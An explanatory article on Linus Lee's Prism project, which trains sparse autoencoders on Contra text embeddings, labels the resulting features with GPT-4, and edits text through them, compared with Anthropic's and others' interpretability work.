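# Prism: Linus Lee's sparse autoencoder features for text embeddings

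## What Prism is and the text model it studies

Prism is a research project about text embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent a sentence or passage. Linus Lee did most of the work between December 2023 and February 2024 as a research engineer at Notion, which makes software for notes and documents. Lee wrote the report at the end of February, then revised and published it in June 2024. The report describes a method for listing, in readable terms, what an embedding records about a text, and for editing the text by changing items on that list.

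When Lee computed the embedding of his report's title, "Prism: mapping interpretable concepts and features in a latent space of language", the attributes that stood out included "Starts with letter 'P'", "Language and linguistic studies", "Discussion of features" and "Technical discourse on formal logic and semantics". GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, had written these labels beforehand from sample sentences. They cover both spelling and subject matter, and some fit better than others. The title mentions features and language but not formal logic.

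In one of the report's headings, Lee claims that "interventions in latent space enable precise and coherent semantic edits to text" and that such edits combine well. For the reverse operation, Lee computed this heading's embedding, added the vector for an attribute labelled "Interrogative sentence structure", and had a model turn the altered embedding back into text. The new text begins "Insights into how can we make precise changes" and ends with "the latent space's text output" and a question mark. It is an ungrammatical question on roughly the same topic, and it omits the claim about combining edits.

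Lee put a working demonstration of Prism on a personal website, but the code stayed private. Lee has said the name comes from the way the tool spreads a text out into something like a spectrum. The underlying text models, a family called Contra, were already free to download. In *Seeing Like a Language Model*, a talk to the MLOps Community, a group for machine-learning engineers, Lee (2024) described Prism as public but "not quite open source", for reasons that were "more logistics than technology". The report's appendix prints the labelling prompts and the code for one editing function, but an outsider has to rely on the prose and formulas for the rest.

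### Features in a latent space

An embedding model turns text of any length into a fixed-length list of numbers, for instance 1,024 of them. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a 1,024-dimensional space, which Lee calls the latent space or embedding space. Texts with similar content tend to lie close together in this space, which makes embeddings useful for search and clustering. But nobody can say what a high value in an individual coordinate, such as the 300th, means.

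Lee uses Prism to find meaningful directions in the embedding space. A direction is a list of 1,024 numbers, and moving a text along it means adding a multiple of that list to the text's embedding. A feature, as Lee uses the word, has such a direction and, ideally, one meaning a person can name, such as "this is a question". Its activation is a number measuring how strongly the feature is present in a particular text. Lee compares a feature to a variable in a computer program and its activation to the variable's current value.

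Two assumptions make it reasonable to look for thousands of these features in a space of only 1,024 dimensions. The first is sparsity, which means that any one text involves very little of what a model can represent. In the MLOps talk, Lee gives the example that a text is unlikely to be both a Python program and a romance novel. The second is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them along overlapping directions.

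Algebra shows why the second depends on the first. Suppose an embedding is a sum of feature directions, x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where each direction d has length 1 and each a is an activation. The dot product of x and d₁ is a₁ + a₂(d₁·d₂) + …, which is the activation we want plus interference from every other active feature. The interference would be zero if all the directions were at right angles, but 1,024 dimensions have room for only 1,024 such directions. Far more fit if small overlaps are allowed. Lee imagines a model placing "talks about cooking" near "memory allocation in C++". If their overlap is 0.1, a recipe with a cooking activation of 1 produces a false reading of 0.1 for C++, which a threshold can discard. The scheme fails when many overlapping features are active together, which sparsity makes uncommon.

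A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network meant to undo this packing. It represents an embedding as a few active features out of thousands, then rebuilds the embedding from them. Lee adapted the technique from work at the AI company Anthropic, chiefly *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which applied it to a one-layer language model.

### Contra, the text autoencoder

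Most embedding models only convert text to numbers. Prism also needs to convert embeddings back to text, because readers can't interpret an edited embedding directly. Lee had already built a model that does both. Lee released the largest version on 30 September 2023, about two months before work on Prism began, according to the upload history of *contra-bottleneck-t5-xl-wikipedia* under Lee's username, thesephist (2023).

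*Bottleneck T5*, Lee's public description of the Contra models, says they are based on T5, a family of Google language models with two halves, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes in a text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces one vector for each, so a ten-token sentence has ten vectors. The decoder writes the output one token at a time, drawing on all of the encoder's vectors at every step through a mechanism called cross-attention. Contra compresses the encoder's vectors into one for any text of up to 512 tokens. This single vector is the bottleneck, and Prism studies it as the text's embedding.

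The network combines the token vectors into one by attention pooling, a weighted average in which each token's weight depends on the text. *Sentence Bottleneck Autoencoders from Transformer Language Models* (Montero, Pappas and Smith, 2021) compares attention pooling with a plain average in an earlier model of similar design. Attention pooling did modestly better on a test of how well embeddings reproduce human judgements of sentence similarity, scoring 81.88 against 80.78.

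Having only one vector creates a difficulty on the decoder's side, which Montero and colleagues also worked through. Cross-attention normally compares a query, computed afresh for each output position, with every vector on offer, and mixes the vectors according to how well they match. With one vector on offer, that vector gets all the weight regardless of the query, and the decoder receives identical input at the first word and the last. Their remedy was a gate. At output position t the network computes

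g_t = σ(GQ_t + G′z),

where Q_t is the query, z is the bottleneck vector, G and G′ are learned matrices, and σ squashes each number into the range from 0 to 1. The network then multiplies the incoming vector by g_t, entry by entry, so different parts of the same embedding get through at different points in the sentence. Contra has a gated layer in the same place. Lee (2023), in *The Hidden Life of Embeddings*, a conference talk, described it only as the part that draws on the embedding to generate text and referred listeners to the code, so its exact formula may differ from this one.

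Lee trained Contra for a single pass over a portion of English Wikipedia, filtered by length. Training hid a random 30% of the tokens in each text, and the network had to restore the full text. The decoder receives everything about the input through one vector, so that vector has to carry wording, word order and punctuation along with the topic. Because some tokens were hidden, the network could lower its error by guessing plausible words as well as by copying the input faithfully.

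The family has four sizes:

| Contra model | Parameters | Dimensions of the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 million | 512 |
| Base | 220 million | 768 |
| Large | 770 million | 1,024 |
| XL | 3 billion | 2,048 |

In all four, the encoder scales every embedding to length 1, and the text decoder rescales its input to length 1 before generating text, so only an embedding's direction affects the output. Adding a vector of equal length at right angles to an embedding gives a sum of length √2, and rescaling then reduces the original embedding's contribution from 1 to about 0.71. Adding a vector twice as long reduces it to about 0.45. A stronger edit therefore weakens the rest of the sentence's contribution, even when the new feature does not overlap with anything already there.

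### What Contra loses in reconstruction

Contra also changes sentences that nobody has edited. Lee ran three test texts through the large model. "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" came back word for word, though T5's original training text very probably contained this stock sentence. The second text began "Hi there! My name is Linus", which came back as "I'm named after Linus", without the greeting. Later in the same sentence, "latent spaces of neural network models" became "neural networks of latent space models". The third text described Notion as a place where one could, among other things, "run an entire company", which the model replaced with "do your own writing". When the models came out, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) described the result in *Bottleneck T5 Text Autoencoder* as the original text "or a close imitation".

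Lee's sample code also has the text decoder pick each token at random from among the more likely candidates, so the same embedding can produce a different sentence on each run.

This makes Prism's edits harder to interpret. When Lee changes one feature and decodes the result, some differences between the old sentence and the new one come from the edit, and others come from Contra's ordinary losses or from chance variation in decoding. One could tell them apart by decoding the unedited embedding several times and comparing the edited text with those versions, but Lee's report compares its edited passages only with the original wording. In the example of the heading that became a question, one cannot tell whether the interrogative feature removed the claim about combining edits or whether the claim would have been lost anyway.

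Training on Wikipedia probably adds to the problem. Lee cautions that Contra may do less well on technical, conversational or otherwise unconventional writing. Yet the passage used for most of the edits in Prism's report is a first-person statement of Lee's research interests, and several of the edited versions switch to the third person, with "her research" or "she" where the original has "I". The Wikipedia training seems a likelier cause of this switch than the edited features, such as seafaring or randomness, although Lee did not test this. A later newsletter, signed Linus, mentions training experiments for a new Contra with a better architecture and a much more diverse dataset.

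### Why embeddings, and what for

In 2023, researchers mostly applied sparse autoencoders to models that generate text token by token, such as those behind chatbots. Lee gives three reasons for studying embeddings instead. First, people think in sentences and paragraphs, and an embedding represents text at that scale, whereas a chat model's internal vectors each belong to a single token. Second, an embedding is a form of "storage at rest" that software computes once and keeps for later use, while a chat model's activations are intermediate results used to predict the next word. Third, as far as Lee knew in December 2023, nobody else was applying sparse autoencoders to embeddings. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Interfacing with AI, with Linus Lee of Notion*, Lee said a little more cautiously that the techniques had not "really been applied to embedding spaces yet".

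The first reason is about design and follows from what Lee wanted to build. Lee's page *Research* describes a long-running effort to improve the notations in which people write and think, including ordinary text. In talks, Lee repeatedly draws a comparison with sound. Audio engineers usually work with a spectrogram, which separates sound into frequencies, rather than the raw vibration, so they can turn down the bass or add reverb to the voices alone. Lee wanted an equivalent tool for prose that would let a writer adjust tone or subject matter directly instead of describing the change to a chatbot. Lee told The Cognitive Revolution that most of the research prototypes were "not good enough to actually be useful" and that the models behind them were probably too small for precise edits.

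By the middle of 2022, Lee could cluster embeddings, measure the distance between them and blend two into a third, but these operations only relate embeddings to one another. They did not explain what a single embedding represented, or what it meant for one to have 0.8 in a position where another had 0.3. Lee wrote that embedding spaces were "glorified ranking algorithms" without some way to give the numbers a meaning.

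A partial workaround was to collect examples of short and long texts, average the embeddings in each group, and use the difference between the averages as a direction for length. Montero and colleagues had similarly made a "sentiment vector" from 100 negative and positive sentences and used it to change the tone of reviews. Lee's 2023 demonstrations used the same method. In *The Hidden Life of Embeddings*, Lee moved the embedding of a description of Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* along one such direction to shorten the text, and showed another direction that made a text more negative. The method works only for attributes that somebody has already thought of and gathered examples for, so it cannot produce an inventory of what the embedding space contains.

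Lee gave that talk in October 2023, the month Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, and added a slide about the paper at the last minute. Lee described the paper's methods to the audience as "unsupervised ways to try to automatically discover these dimensions inside models". By December, Lee was trying the approach on Contra.

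## Training the sparse autoencoders and the debt to Anthropic

Lee took the training text from MiniPile, a filtered subset of the Pile, a large public collection of English text for training language models. Lee split the documents into about 31 million sentences, embedded each one with Contra, and trained the SAE on the resulting vectors. The SAE has no access to the words themselves.

This text is broader than the Wikipedia articles Lee trained Contra on. The features found in MiniPile include "JavaScript and jQuery code snippets" and "Presence of web URLs". A feature like this can appear whenever Contra embeds code recognisably differently from prose, even if Contra's text decoder couldn't write JavaScript from that embedding. Bricken and colleagues trained both their language model and their SAEs on the Pile, so they had no such mismatch in training data.

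### The network and its loss

The SAE has two layers. The SAE encoder turns an embedding x into a list of feature activations f, and the SAE decoder turns f into an approximate copy of the embedding, x̂:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

For the large Contra model, x has 1,024 entries and f has 8,192. The SAE encoder first subtracts b_d, a learned baseline common to all embeddings. The matrix W_e has one row per feature, and the dot product of each row with the centred embedding measures how well the two match. The encoder then adds the feature's entry in b_e, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. A negative entry in b_e therefore acts as a threshold that removes weak false readings, like the 0.1 for C++ that a recipe produced in the earlier example. To rebuild the embedding, the SAE decoder multiplies each feature's direction, a column of W_d, by the feature's activation,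 sums the results and adds b_d back.

A feature's row in W_e can point in a different direction from its column in W_d. Bricken and colleagues found that when several features have similar directions, training tilts their rows apart, so each responds less to its neighbours. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whose replication appears alongside their paper, measured a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between a feature's row and its column, where 1 means identical directions.

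Training adjusts all these weights to minimise a loss, averaged over the sentences:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the embedding and the autoencoder's copy of it. In the second term, an L1 penalty, ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the activations, and the sparsity weight λ sets how much each unit of activation adds to the loss.

Suppose a centred embedding consists of 0.6 times one feature direction plus 0.08 times another at right angles to it, and λ is 0.2. Here are four ways for the SAE to describe it:

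| Activations of the two features | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.08 | 0 | 0.136 | 0.136 |
| 0.6 and 0 | 0.0064 | 0.12 | 0.1264 |
| 0.5 and 0 | 0.0164 | 0.1 | 0.1164 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.3664 | 0 | 0.3664 |

An inexact description can have a lower loss than the exact one. Dropping the faint feature adds 0.0064 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.016, and lowering the strong feature from 0.6 to 0.5 reduces the loss again. For any direction at right angles to the others, the best activation is the true amount minus λ/2, or zero if that is negative. A higher λ sets more features to zero and makes the remaining activations too small, an effect researchers call shrinkage.

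Lee's formulas match those of Bricken and colleagues symbol for symbol. Their paper also requires every column of W_d to have length 1, a condition Lee's text leaves out. Without it, the SAE could cut the penalty in half and leave x̂ unchanged by halving all its activations and doubling the length of every column. Lee writes that the SAE "closely follows" Anthropic's design, so the private code probably includes the condition. Lee also mentions "some training and architectural modifications", but the formulas show no change of architecture.

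### Keeping features alive

The penalty pushes a feature's activation down every time the feature fires. If training pushes it below zero on every sentence, ReLU outputs zero and small changes to the feature's weights no longer affect the loss, so the gradient is zero and the feature stays dead. Lee found it easy to kill too many features this way when λ was high early in training. He prevented this by raising λ from zero to its full value over the first quarter of training. Anthropic's informal research notes, *Circuits Updates* (April 2024), describe a shorter ramp, over the first 5% of training.

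Lee later added Ghost Grads, which Anthropic had introduced in the January issue, and "saw meaningful improvements". The method gives dead features a gradient again. It computes the residual, the part of the input that the SAE did not reconstruct. It then runs the dead features through the SAE on their own, with an exponential function in place of ReLU, so that each has a positive activation and responds to training. It scales their combined output to half the length of the residual and measures the distance between the two. It then rescales this distance to the size of the ordinary reconstruction error and adds it to the loss. Over many steps, the dead features shift towards reconstructing what the live ones miss.

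Anthropic changed its mind about Ghost Grads within weeks. In February it disclosed a bug that had marked every feature as dead at the start of training, and reported that the training loss was lower with the bug than without it. Ghost Grads had helped a great deal on one-layer models but made little difference in early tests on larger ones. In March Anthropic wrote that, after other changes and bug fixes, Ghost Grads and several other earlier interventions no longer produced meaningful gains. By April it had dropped the method because fewer than 1% of its features were dead at the end of training anyway.

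This is compatible with Lee's experience. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* compared Ghost Grads with resampling, an older remedy from Bricken and colleagues that periodically resets dead features to fit badly reconstructed inputs. Ghost Grads did better than no remedy but usually worse than resampling, until the team scaled the extra Ghost Grads loss by the fraction of dead features. Lee had skipped resampling to keep the code simple, so Lee's improvement was over no remedy.

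Lee also set β₁ to 0, on Anthropic's recommendation. Adam, the algorithm that updates the weights, normally averages each new gradient with earlier ones, and β₁ controls how much of the old average it keeps. At 0, only the current batch determines the direction of the step. Google DeepMind found that setting β₁ to 0 sometimes helped and sometimes made no difference. Anthropic had returned to using 0.9 by April.

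Each SAE went through the data twice, in batches of 512 to 1,024 sentences, or roughly 60,000 to 120,000 updates. Lee thought it essential to keep training well after the loss had levelled off, but later doubted whether the second pass had helped and recommended gathering more text instead. Bricken and colleagues had already advised against repeating data, and they list repeated passes among the causes of dead features. They trained on about 8 billion vectors, some 260 times as many as Lee had. A small dataset hurts rare features most, because an attribute that occurs in one sentence in a million has only 31 examples in Lee's data.

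### How many features Lee found

Besides loss and sparsity, Lee judged a training run by its feature densities. A feature's density is the fraction of training sentences on which it is active, and Lee plotted a histogram of the natural logarithms of these fractions. A feature active on one sentence in 1,000 sits at −6.9, and one active on one in 100,000 sits at −11.5. The histogram for the large Contra model's finished SAE has a large spike at the far left and a smaller bump to its right. The spike consists of dead and ultra-rare features that "don't seem very interpretable", and the interpretable ones are in the bump. Lee considered a prominent "second bump" the most reliable additional sign of a good SAE.

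Bricken and colleagues had reported the same shape. In one of their runs, features in the rarer cluster fired on about one token in 10 million, and those in the denser cluster on about one in 100,000. From informal inspection, they thought almost all features in the denser cluster were interpretable and almost none in the rarer one were. Anthropic's February notes attribute the rarer cluster to the sparsity penalty, which suppresses features before their directions become useful.

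Lee tried dictionaries 8, 16, 32 and 64 times as wide as the embedding and got good results only at 8. Lee believed the wider ones needed quite different settings but had no time to explore them. The dictionaries Lee kept have 4,096 entries for Contra's small model, 6,144 for the base model, 8,192 for the large and 16,384 for the XL, or 34,816 altogether.

Lee's headline claim is that SAEs can discover "tens of thousands of human-interpretable features in text embedding models". No single dictionary here is big enough for that. Reaching even 20,000 across all four would require 57% of the entries to be alive and interpretable, and that total would count a concept again for each model that has it, as with the features about Christianity that Lee shows in all four. In Nanda's replication of the Anthropic work, more than half the features fell into the ultra-rare cluster, and a similar share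 in Prism would leave fewer than 17,408 across the four models. Lee published maps of the features whose labels passed a confidence threshold, but doesn't say in the text how many there are or how many features are in the spike. It would be safer to claim thousands of features per model.

The text also omits the reconstruction error, the average number of features active per sentence and the final value of λ. A reader needs the first two to judge how much of an embedding the features account for and how short the resulting list is. In Anthropic's April notes, raising λ from 2 to 10 on one layer of a four-layer language model cut the average number of active features from 82 to 9 and raised the normalised error from 0.10 to 0.25. These values of λ don't carry over directly to Prism, because Anthropic first rescales its vectors to an average length of √n, where n is the number of dimensions.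 For 1,024 dimensions that length is 32, so Anthropic's usual λ of 5 corresponds to 5/32, or about 0.16, for Contra's embeddings of length 1.

Lee reports that larger Contra models have more interpretable and more specific features when all other settings are equal. But the XL model's dictionary also has four times as many entries as the small model's, because Lee fixed the ratio of dictionary size to embedding size. Bricken and colleagues found that features became more specific when they enlarged the dictionary without changing the model. They found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, with 512 entries, three with 4,096, and many more with 16,384. They call this feature splitting, and it could explain some or all of the greater specificity Lee found in the larger models.

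### Prism beside Anthropic's two papers

Lee worked on Prism between two large Anthropic studies, the one by Bricken and colleagues and a successor from May 2024. The later study, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models.

| | Bricken and colleagues | Prism | Templeton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
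| Model studied | One-layer language model | Contra, 60 million to 3 billion parameters | Claude 3 Sonnet |
| Vector decomposed | 512 neuron activations at each token | One embedding per sentence, 512 to 2,048 dimensions | Internal state at each token, halfway through the model |
| SAE training data | 8 billion vectors | 31 million vectors, used twice | Text only, a single pass |
| Entries in the dictionary | 512 to 131,072 | 4,096 to 16,384 | About 1, 4 and 34 million |
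| Fit | 79% of the layer's contribution recovered with 4,096 features | Not given in the text | At least 65% of variance explained |

Lee's SAE differs most from Bricken and colleagues' in its unit of analysis. Theirs works on individual tokens. One of their features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Because each token has its own activations, the researchers could show exactly where in a text the feature fires. Lee's SAE receives one vector for a whole sentence, so a feature such as "Presence of modal verbs 'can' or 'could'" applies to the sentence and not to a position in it. A sentence probably needs more active features than a token does, because it has a topic, a tone, a grammatical form and particular words all at once, but nobody can check this without Lee's figures.

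Templeton and colleagues found features for the Golden Gate Bridge and for security flaws in code. Many of their features respond to the same idea in several languages and in images, even though the SAEs were trained only on text. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. Larger dictionaries had a higher share of dead features: about 2% with 1 million entries, 35% with 4 million and 65% with 34 million. So Lee's difficulties with wide dictionaries were not unique to embeddings or to a small budget.

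Bricken and colleagues also ran a control that Lee's report lacks. They randomly shuffled their language model's weights and trained an SAE on the result, to see which features came from the text rather than from what the model had learned. Many of the new features fired on one particular token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. Yet when a language model scored how well short explanations predicted the activations, the shuffled model's features had a higher median score than those from the original model. A readable label is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. Prism's editing results are better evidence, because the SAE trains without the text decoder and its loss doesn't reward directions that change the decoded text in the right way.

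Lee credits Anthropic for the network, the loss, the density test, Ghost Grads and the β₁ setting. Lee also cites Cunningham and colleagues' *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), a parallel study of SAEs on small language models, but used standard random starting weights, as Anthropic had, instead of that paper's orthogonal ones. Bricken and colleagues had already influenced a model's output by holding features at high values and sampling the text that followed. Lee applied these methods to whole-sentence embeddings in a model that can decode them, and added a cheaper way to score labels and an editing method called feature gradients. The gradual increase in λ also seems to have come from Lee's own experiments. Prism does not depend on the work on Claude 3 Sonnet or OpenAI's work on GPT-4, which were both concurrent with it.

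### Other embedding models and the move to top-k

Lee had tried the technique only on Contra, a model that few other people use, but expected it to "transfer very well to any reasonably good embedding model". Lee based this on an earlier experiment in mapping Contra's latent space onto that of text-embedding-ada-002, a commercial OpenAI model. A successful mapping would suggest that the two models encode similar information, but it would not show that an SAE trained on OpenAI's embeddings finds features people can name.

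Lee planned to try an open embedding model from the company Nomic next. The developer Ian Johnson trained SAEs on the text version of that model, nomic-embed-text-v1.5, and released the code as *LatentSAE*. Johnson first used 25 million embeddings, slightly fewer than Lee, then prepared ten times as many because the training curves suggested more data would help. His SAEs have 24,576 and 98,304 features, which are 32 and 128 times the 768 dimensions of Nomic's embedding.

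Johnson's SAEs also enforce sparsity differently. The encoder keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, and training minimises the reconstruction error without penalising the size of the activations. In the example above, with k = 1, the strong feature keeps its full activation of 0.6 instead of shrinking to 0.5, and the faint one disappears. The researcher also chooses the number of active features directly, whereas Lee had to find a λ that produced a suitable number.

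Removing shrinkage does not guarantee better features. Anthropic's February notes describe trying to remove it with a penalty that stops growing once a feature is strongly active. The SAEs reconstructed better for the same number of active features, but the features were much harder to interpret because many of them fired too often. Johnson tried top-k with k set to 64 and 128, and noted that a smaller k makes the features more interpretable but increases the error. Johnson was unsure how to measure the difference in quality. The texts were chunks of 500 tokens, and Johnson suspected that each embedding blended many features from across the chunk. Shorter chunks of about 100 tokens might separate them better, and Lee's single sentences are shorter still.

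Other researchers have since trained SAEs on embeddings used for search and classification. O'Neill and colleagues did so in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), and *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) reports SAEs with k from 32 to 128 on SimLM, a passage retrieval model. These studies support Lee's expectation that the technique would work beyond Contra, but they don't test Prism's editing method, which needs a text decoder.

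SONAR, a multilingual text autoencoder from Meta, is the largest by scale in the *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders*, with about 100 billion tokens of training text. In *SONAR SAEs*, Pochinkov and Darmawan released a dictionary of 131,072 features for SONAR's 1,024-dimensional embeddings, 16 times as many as Lee had for a Contra embedding of the same size. They set k, the number of active features, to an average of 64 per sentence across each training batch, so a complicated sentence can use more than 64 and a simple one fewer. Training took about 32 hours on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor, so a small team could train a dictionary 128 times as wide as the embedding.

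## Labelling the features and reading text through them

A trained SAE identifies its features only by number. To learn what a feature responds to, someone has to read the sentences that activate it and work out what they have in common. The SAE for the large Contra model alone has 8,192 features, so Lee used GPT-4 to do this in two steps.

### How GPT-4 writes and scores a label

To label each feature, Lee gave GPT-4 the 50 training sentences that activated the feature most strongly, or as many of them as fit into 3,000 tokens, along with up to 3,000 tokens of sentences that didn't activate it. Lee asked for the most specific attribute that all the activating sentences share and none of the others have. GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, described the attribute at some length, and then condensed the description into a label of four to eight words.

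Left to itself, GPT-4 tends to write labels that are too general. Lee's example is "Coherent, factual English sentences", which fits almost everything in the dataset and usually means that the feature has no obvious meaning. Lee added a scoring step to filter these out. GPT-4 receives a list of up to 4,000 tokens of sentences, together with the description, and estimates what percentage of them fit it. Lee gets one estimate for strongly activating sentences and another for non-activating ones, and subtracts:

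confidence = (share of strongly activating sentences that fit) − (share of non-activating sentences that fit)

Here are two invented examples. Suppose GPT-4 labels a feature "References to a city by name" and judges that the label fits 94% of the activating sentences and 3% of the non-activating ones. The confidence score is 0.91. Another feature gets the label "Grammatical sentences conveying information", which fits 98% of the activating sentences and 95% of the non-activating ones. Its score is 0.03, even though the label fits a slightly larger share of the activating sentences than the first label did.

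The scoring prompt contains GPT-4's longer description, not the short label. Prism's interface shows the score next to the short label, so a vague label can appear beside a high score that is actually for a more precise description.

Lee found that the score agreed with personal judgement of the labels, but did not publish a measurement of the agreement. Lee also used the score to choose between SAEs, by counting how many features in each training run scored above thresholds such as 0.75, 0.9 or 0.99. This let one person compare many more settings than reading labels would have allowed. Because the final SAEs were chosen partly for their high scores, those scores are not an independent check on their quality.

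### What simulation costs, and the cheaper alternatives

Lee simplified a method from OpenAI. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 explain individual neurons in GPT-2, an older language model. GPT-4 then received only the explanation and a new piece of text, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. Each explanation's score measured how well these predictions matched the real activations. OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons and acknowledged that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those people wrote.

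Simulation is a harder test than Lee's because an explanation has to predict how strongly a neuron responds as well as whether it does. It also uses more tokens. The research group EleutherAI measured about 24,000 prompt tokens for simulating five examples, while Lee's two scoring prompts together hold at most 8,000 tokens of sentences and cover many more examples.

EleutherAI tried two cheaper tests in July 2024. In detection, a language model reads several passages and uses the feature's explanation to pick out the ones that should activate it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passages are marked, and the model decides whether those are the tokens that activated the feature. At the prices of the time, scoring a million features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have cost $2,540 by either method and $96,000 by simulation. EleutherAI estimated that explaining and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features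 would cost $8,500 with Claude or $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores correlated with simulation scores at 0.61.

Fuzzing doesn't suit Prism because each feature has one activation per sentence and none for individual tokens. Detection would work without changes. It requires a separate judgement on each passage, which one can check against the real activation, whereas Lee asks for a single percentage for the whole list.

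### What the confidence score leaves untested

EleutherAI drew its activating passages from every tenth of the activation range, while Lee used only the strongest ones to write labels and, it seems, to score them. EleutherAI found that labels written from only the top examples were too narrow, and that labels written from a spread of examples did better across the full range. Weak activations were also harder to predict. A Prism label could therefore fit the 50 strongest sentences perfectly but poorly describe the thousands of others that activate the feature.

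A feature can also have a second meaning that doesn't appear in its most strongly activating sentences. Lee concedes this and calls it the "interpretability illusion". Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, found a feature in E5, an embedding model used for search, that responds to the football club Ajax, to ships named Ajax and to the Greek hero. If the 50 strongest sentences had all been about football, a label such as "Dutch football club" would have scored close to 1 under Lee's method. The sentences about ships would have been among the middling activations, which neither of Lee's prompts covers.

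GPT-4 probably graded its labels on the same sentences it had used to write them. Lee mentions no separate set of sentences for scoring, and Prism's data format stores only one list of activating examples and one list of non-activating examples per feature.

A label for a rare feature can have a high confidence score and still be too broad. Suppose the invented city feature is active on one sentence in 1,000. In a million sentences, 1,000 activate it, and if the 94% holds for all of them, 940 name a city. But 3% of the other 999,000 sentences, or about 30,000, also name a city. About 97% of the sentences that fit the label would then fail to activate the feature, which might respond only to cities in France, yet the confidence score would still be 0.91. Testing the label on randomly chosen non-activating sentences rarely reveals this kind of error. EleutherAI suggests using sentences that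 activate features with similar directions, which would include sentences about cities outside France.

O'Neill and colleagues came closer to a proper test on embeddings in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, which used OpenAI embeddings of scientific abstracts. One model labelled each feature from its five strongest abstracts, and another predicted whether the feature would be active on six more, three of which activated it. The median correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy, depending on the SAE, and 0.65 to 0.71 for computer science. Six abstracts are very few for judging any one feature, but the medians suggest that labels for embedding features often predict new cases. The correlations fell as the dictionaries grew and more features were active at once, probably because finer features are harder to describe.

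Even an explanation with a high simulation score can be inaccurate. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested OpenAI's explanations, including those for the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 had rated as best explained. When those explanations implied that a neuron would be active, they were right only 64% of the time.

### The features Lee found

Lee's labels range from the subject of a sentence to its first letter:

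| Kind of feature | Examples of labels |
|---|---|
| Subject matter | "Railway and Train References", "Sweet Treats and Baking", "References to cellular biology" |
| Tone | "High intensity/emotionality" |
| Wording | "Starts with the letter 'L'", "Beginning with 'Despite' indicating contrast" |
| Grammar and structure | "First-person narrative quotes", "Comma-separated, descriptive adjective sequences" |
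| Numbers | "Presence of the numbers 12 or 13", "Presence of ordered number sequences" |
| Language | "Written in French language" |

Some labels need a person to interpret them. GPT-4 named one feature "Starts with special character", and Lee found from the sentences that the character was the hyphen at the start of a bulleted item. When Lee ran Prism on a sentence about which features "activate strongly", one of the top features was labelled "High intensity/emotionality". The sentence is not emotional, and the feature seems to have responded to the word "strongly". Another top feature, "Discussion of text formatting", has no clear connection with the sentence.

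Lee picked most of these examples by hand for a gallery and described them as "cherry-picked". Lee did not systematically study any dictionary, so the gallery shows the variety of the features but not what a typical one is like, or whether topics outnumber points of grammar. Shin and Kim's examples from E5 are similar, and include features for the number 21, quotations, music reviews and sentences with "there is". An embedding built for search evidently also retains some information about wording and grammar, even though a search model, unlike Contra, never has to reproduce the sentence.

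Christianity is Lee's main example of how features become more detailed as the Contra models get larger. The small model has one feature for religious themes, which activates on references to God, the Bible and Jesus Christ, and another for institutions such as the Catholic Church. The base model has many more, including one for mentions of "God" and one for sin and salvation. In the large model, Lee found a feature for Bible verses and one for the end times and resurrection. The XL model has features for apocalyptic themes and for the interpretation of verses, and it distinguishes verses with their numbers from verses without them. Feature splitting in the larger dictionaries could explain some of this detail.

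### What a high score proves

Bricken and colleagues' shuffled one-layer model had already shown that features can score well without reflecting anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a broader test on Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

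- the normal trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, but keeping the trained vectors that represent each token at the input and output
- a control, in which the trained model receives fresh random noise in place of every token

Heap and colleagues trained each SAE on 100 million tokens and kept 32 features active per token. They sampled 100 features from each SAE, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write the explanations, and scored them mainly by fuzzing. Each score is the probability that the scorer ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The randomised versions did worse in the smallest models, but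 the gap was narrower in larger ones. Training some of the SAEs on a billion tokens gave similar results.

Features in the randomised models tended to respond to one token or a few, while later layers of the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens. One feature of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, for example, is active on the word "trainers", whether it means tennis coaches or running shoes. Such a feature is easy to explain and gets a good score, but some of the features that responded to many tokens also had good explanations. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that an average score doesn't show whether SAEs have found anything of interest in a trained model. Randomised models may score well because language is already sparse, since any particular word is rare, and a random network preserves this sparsity.

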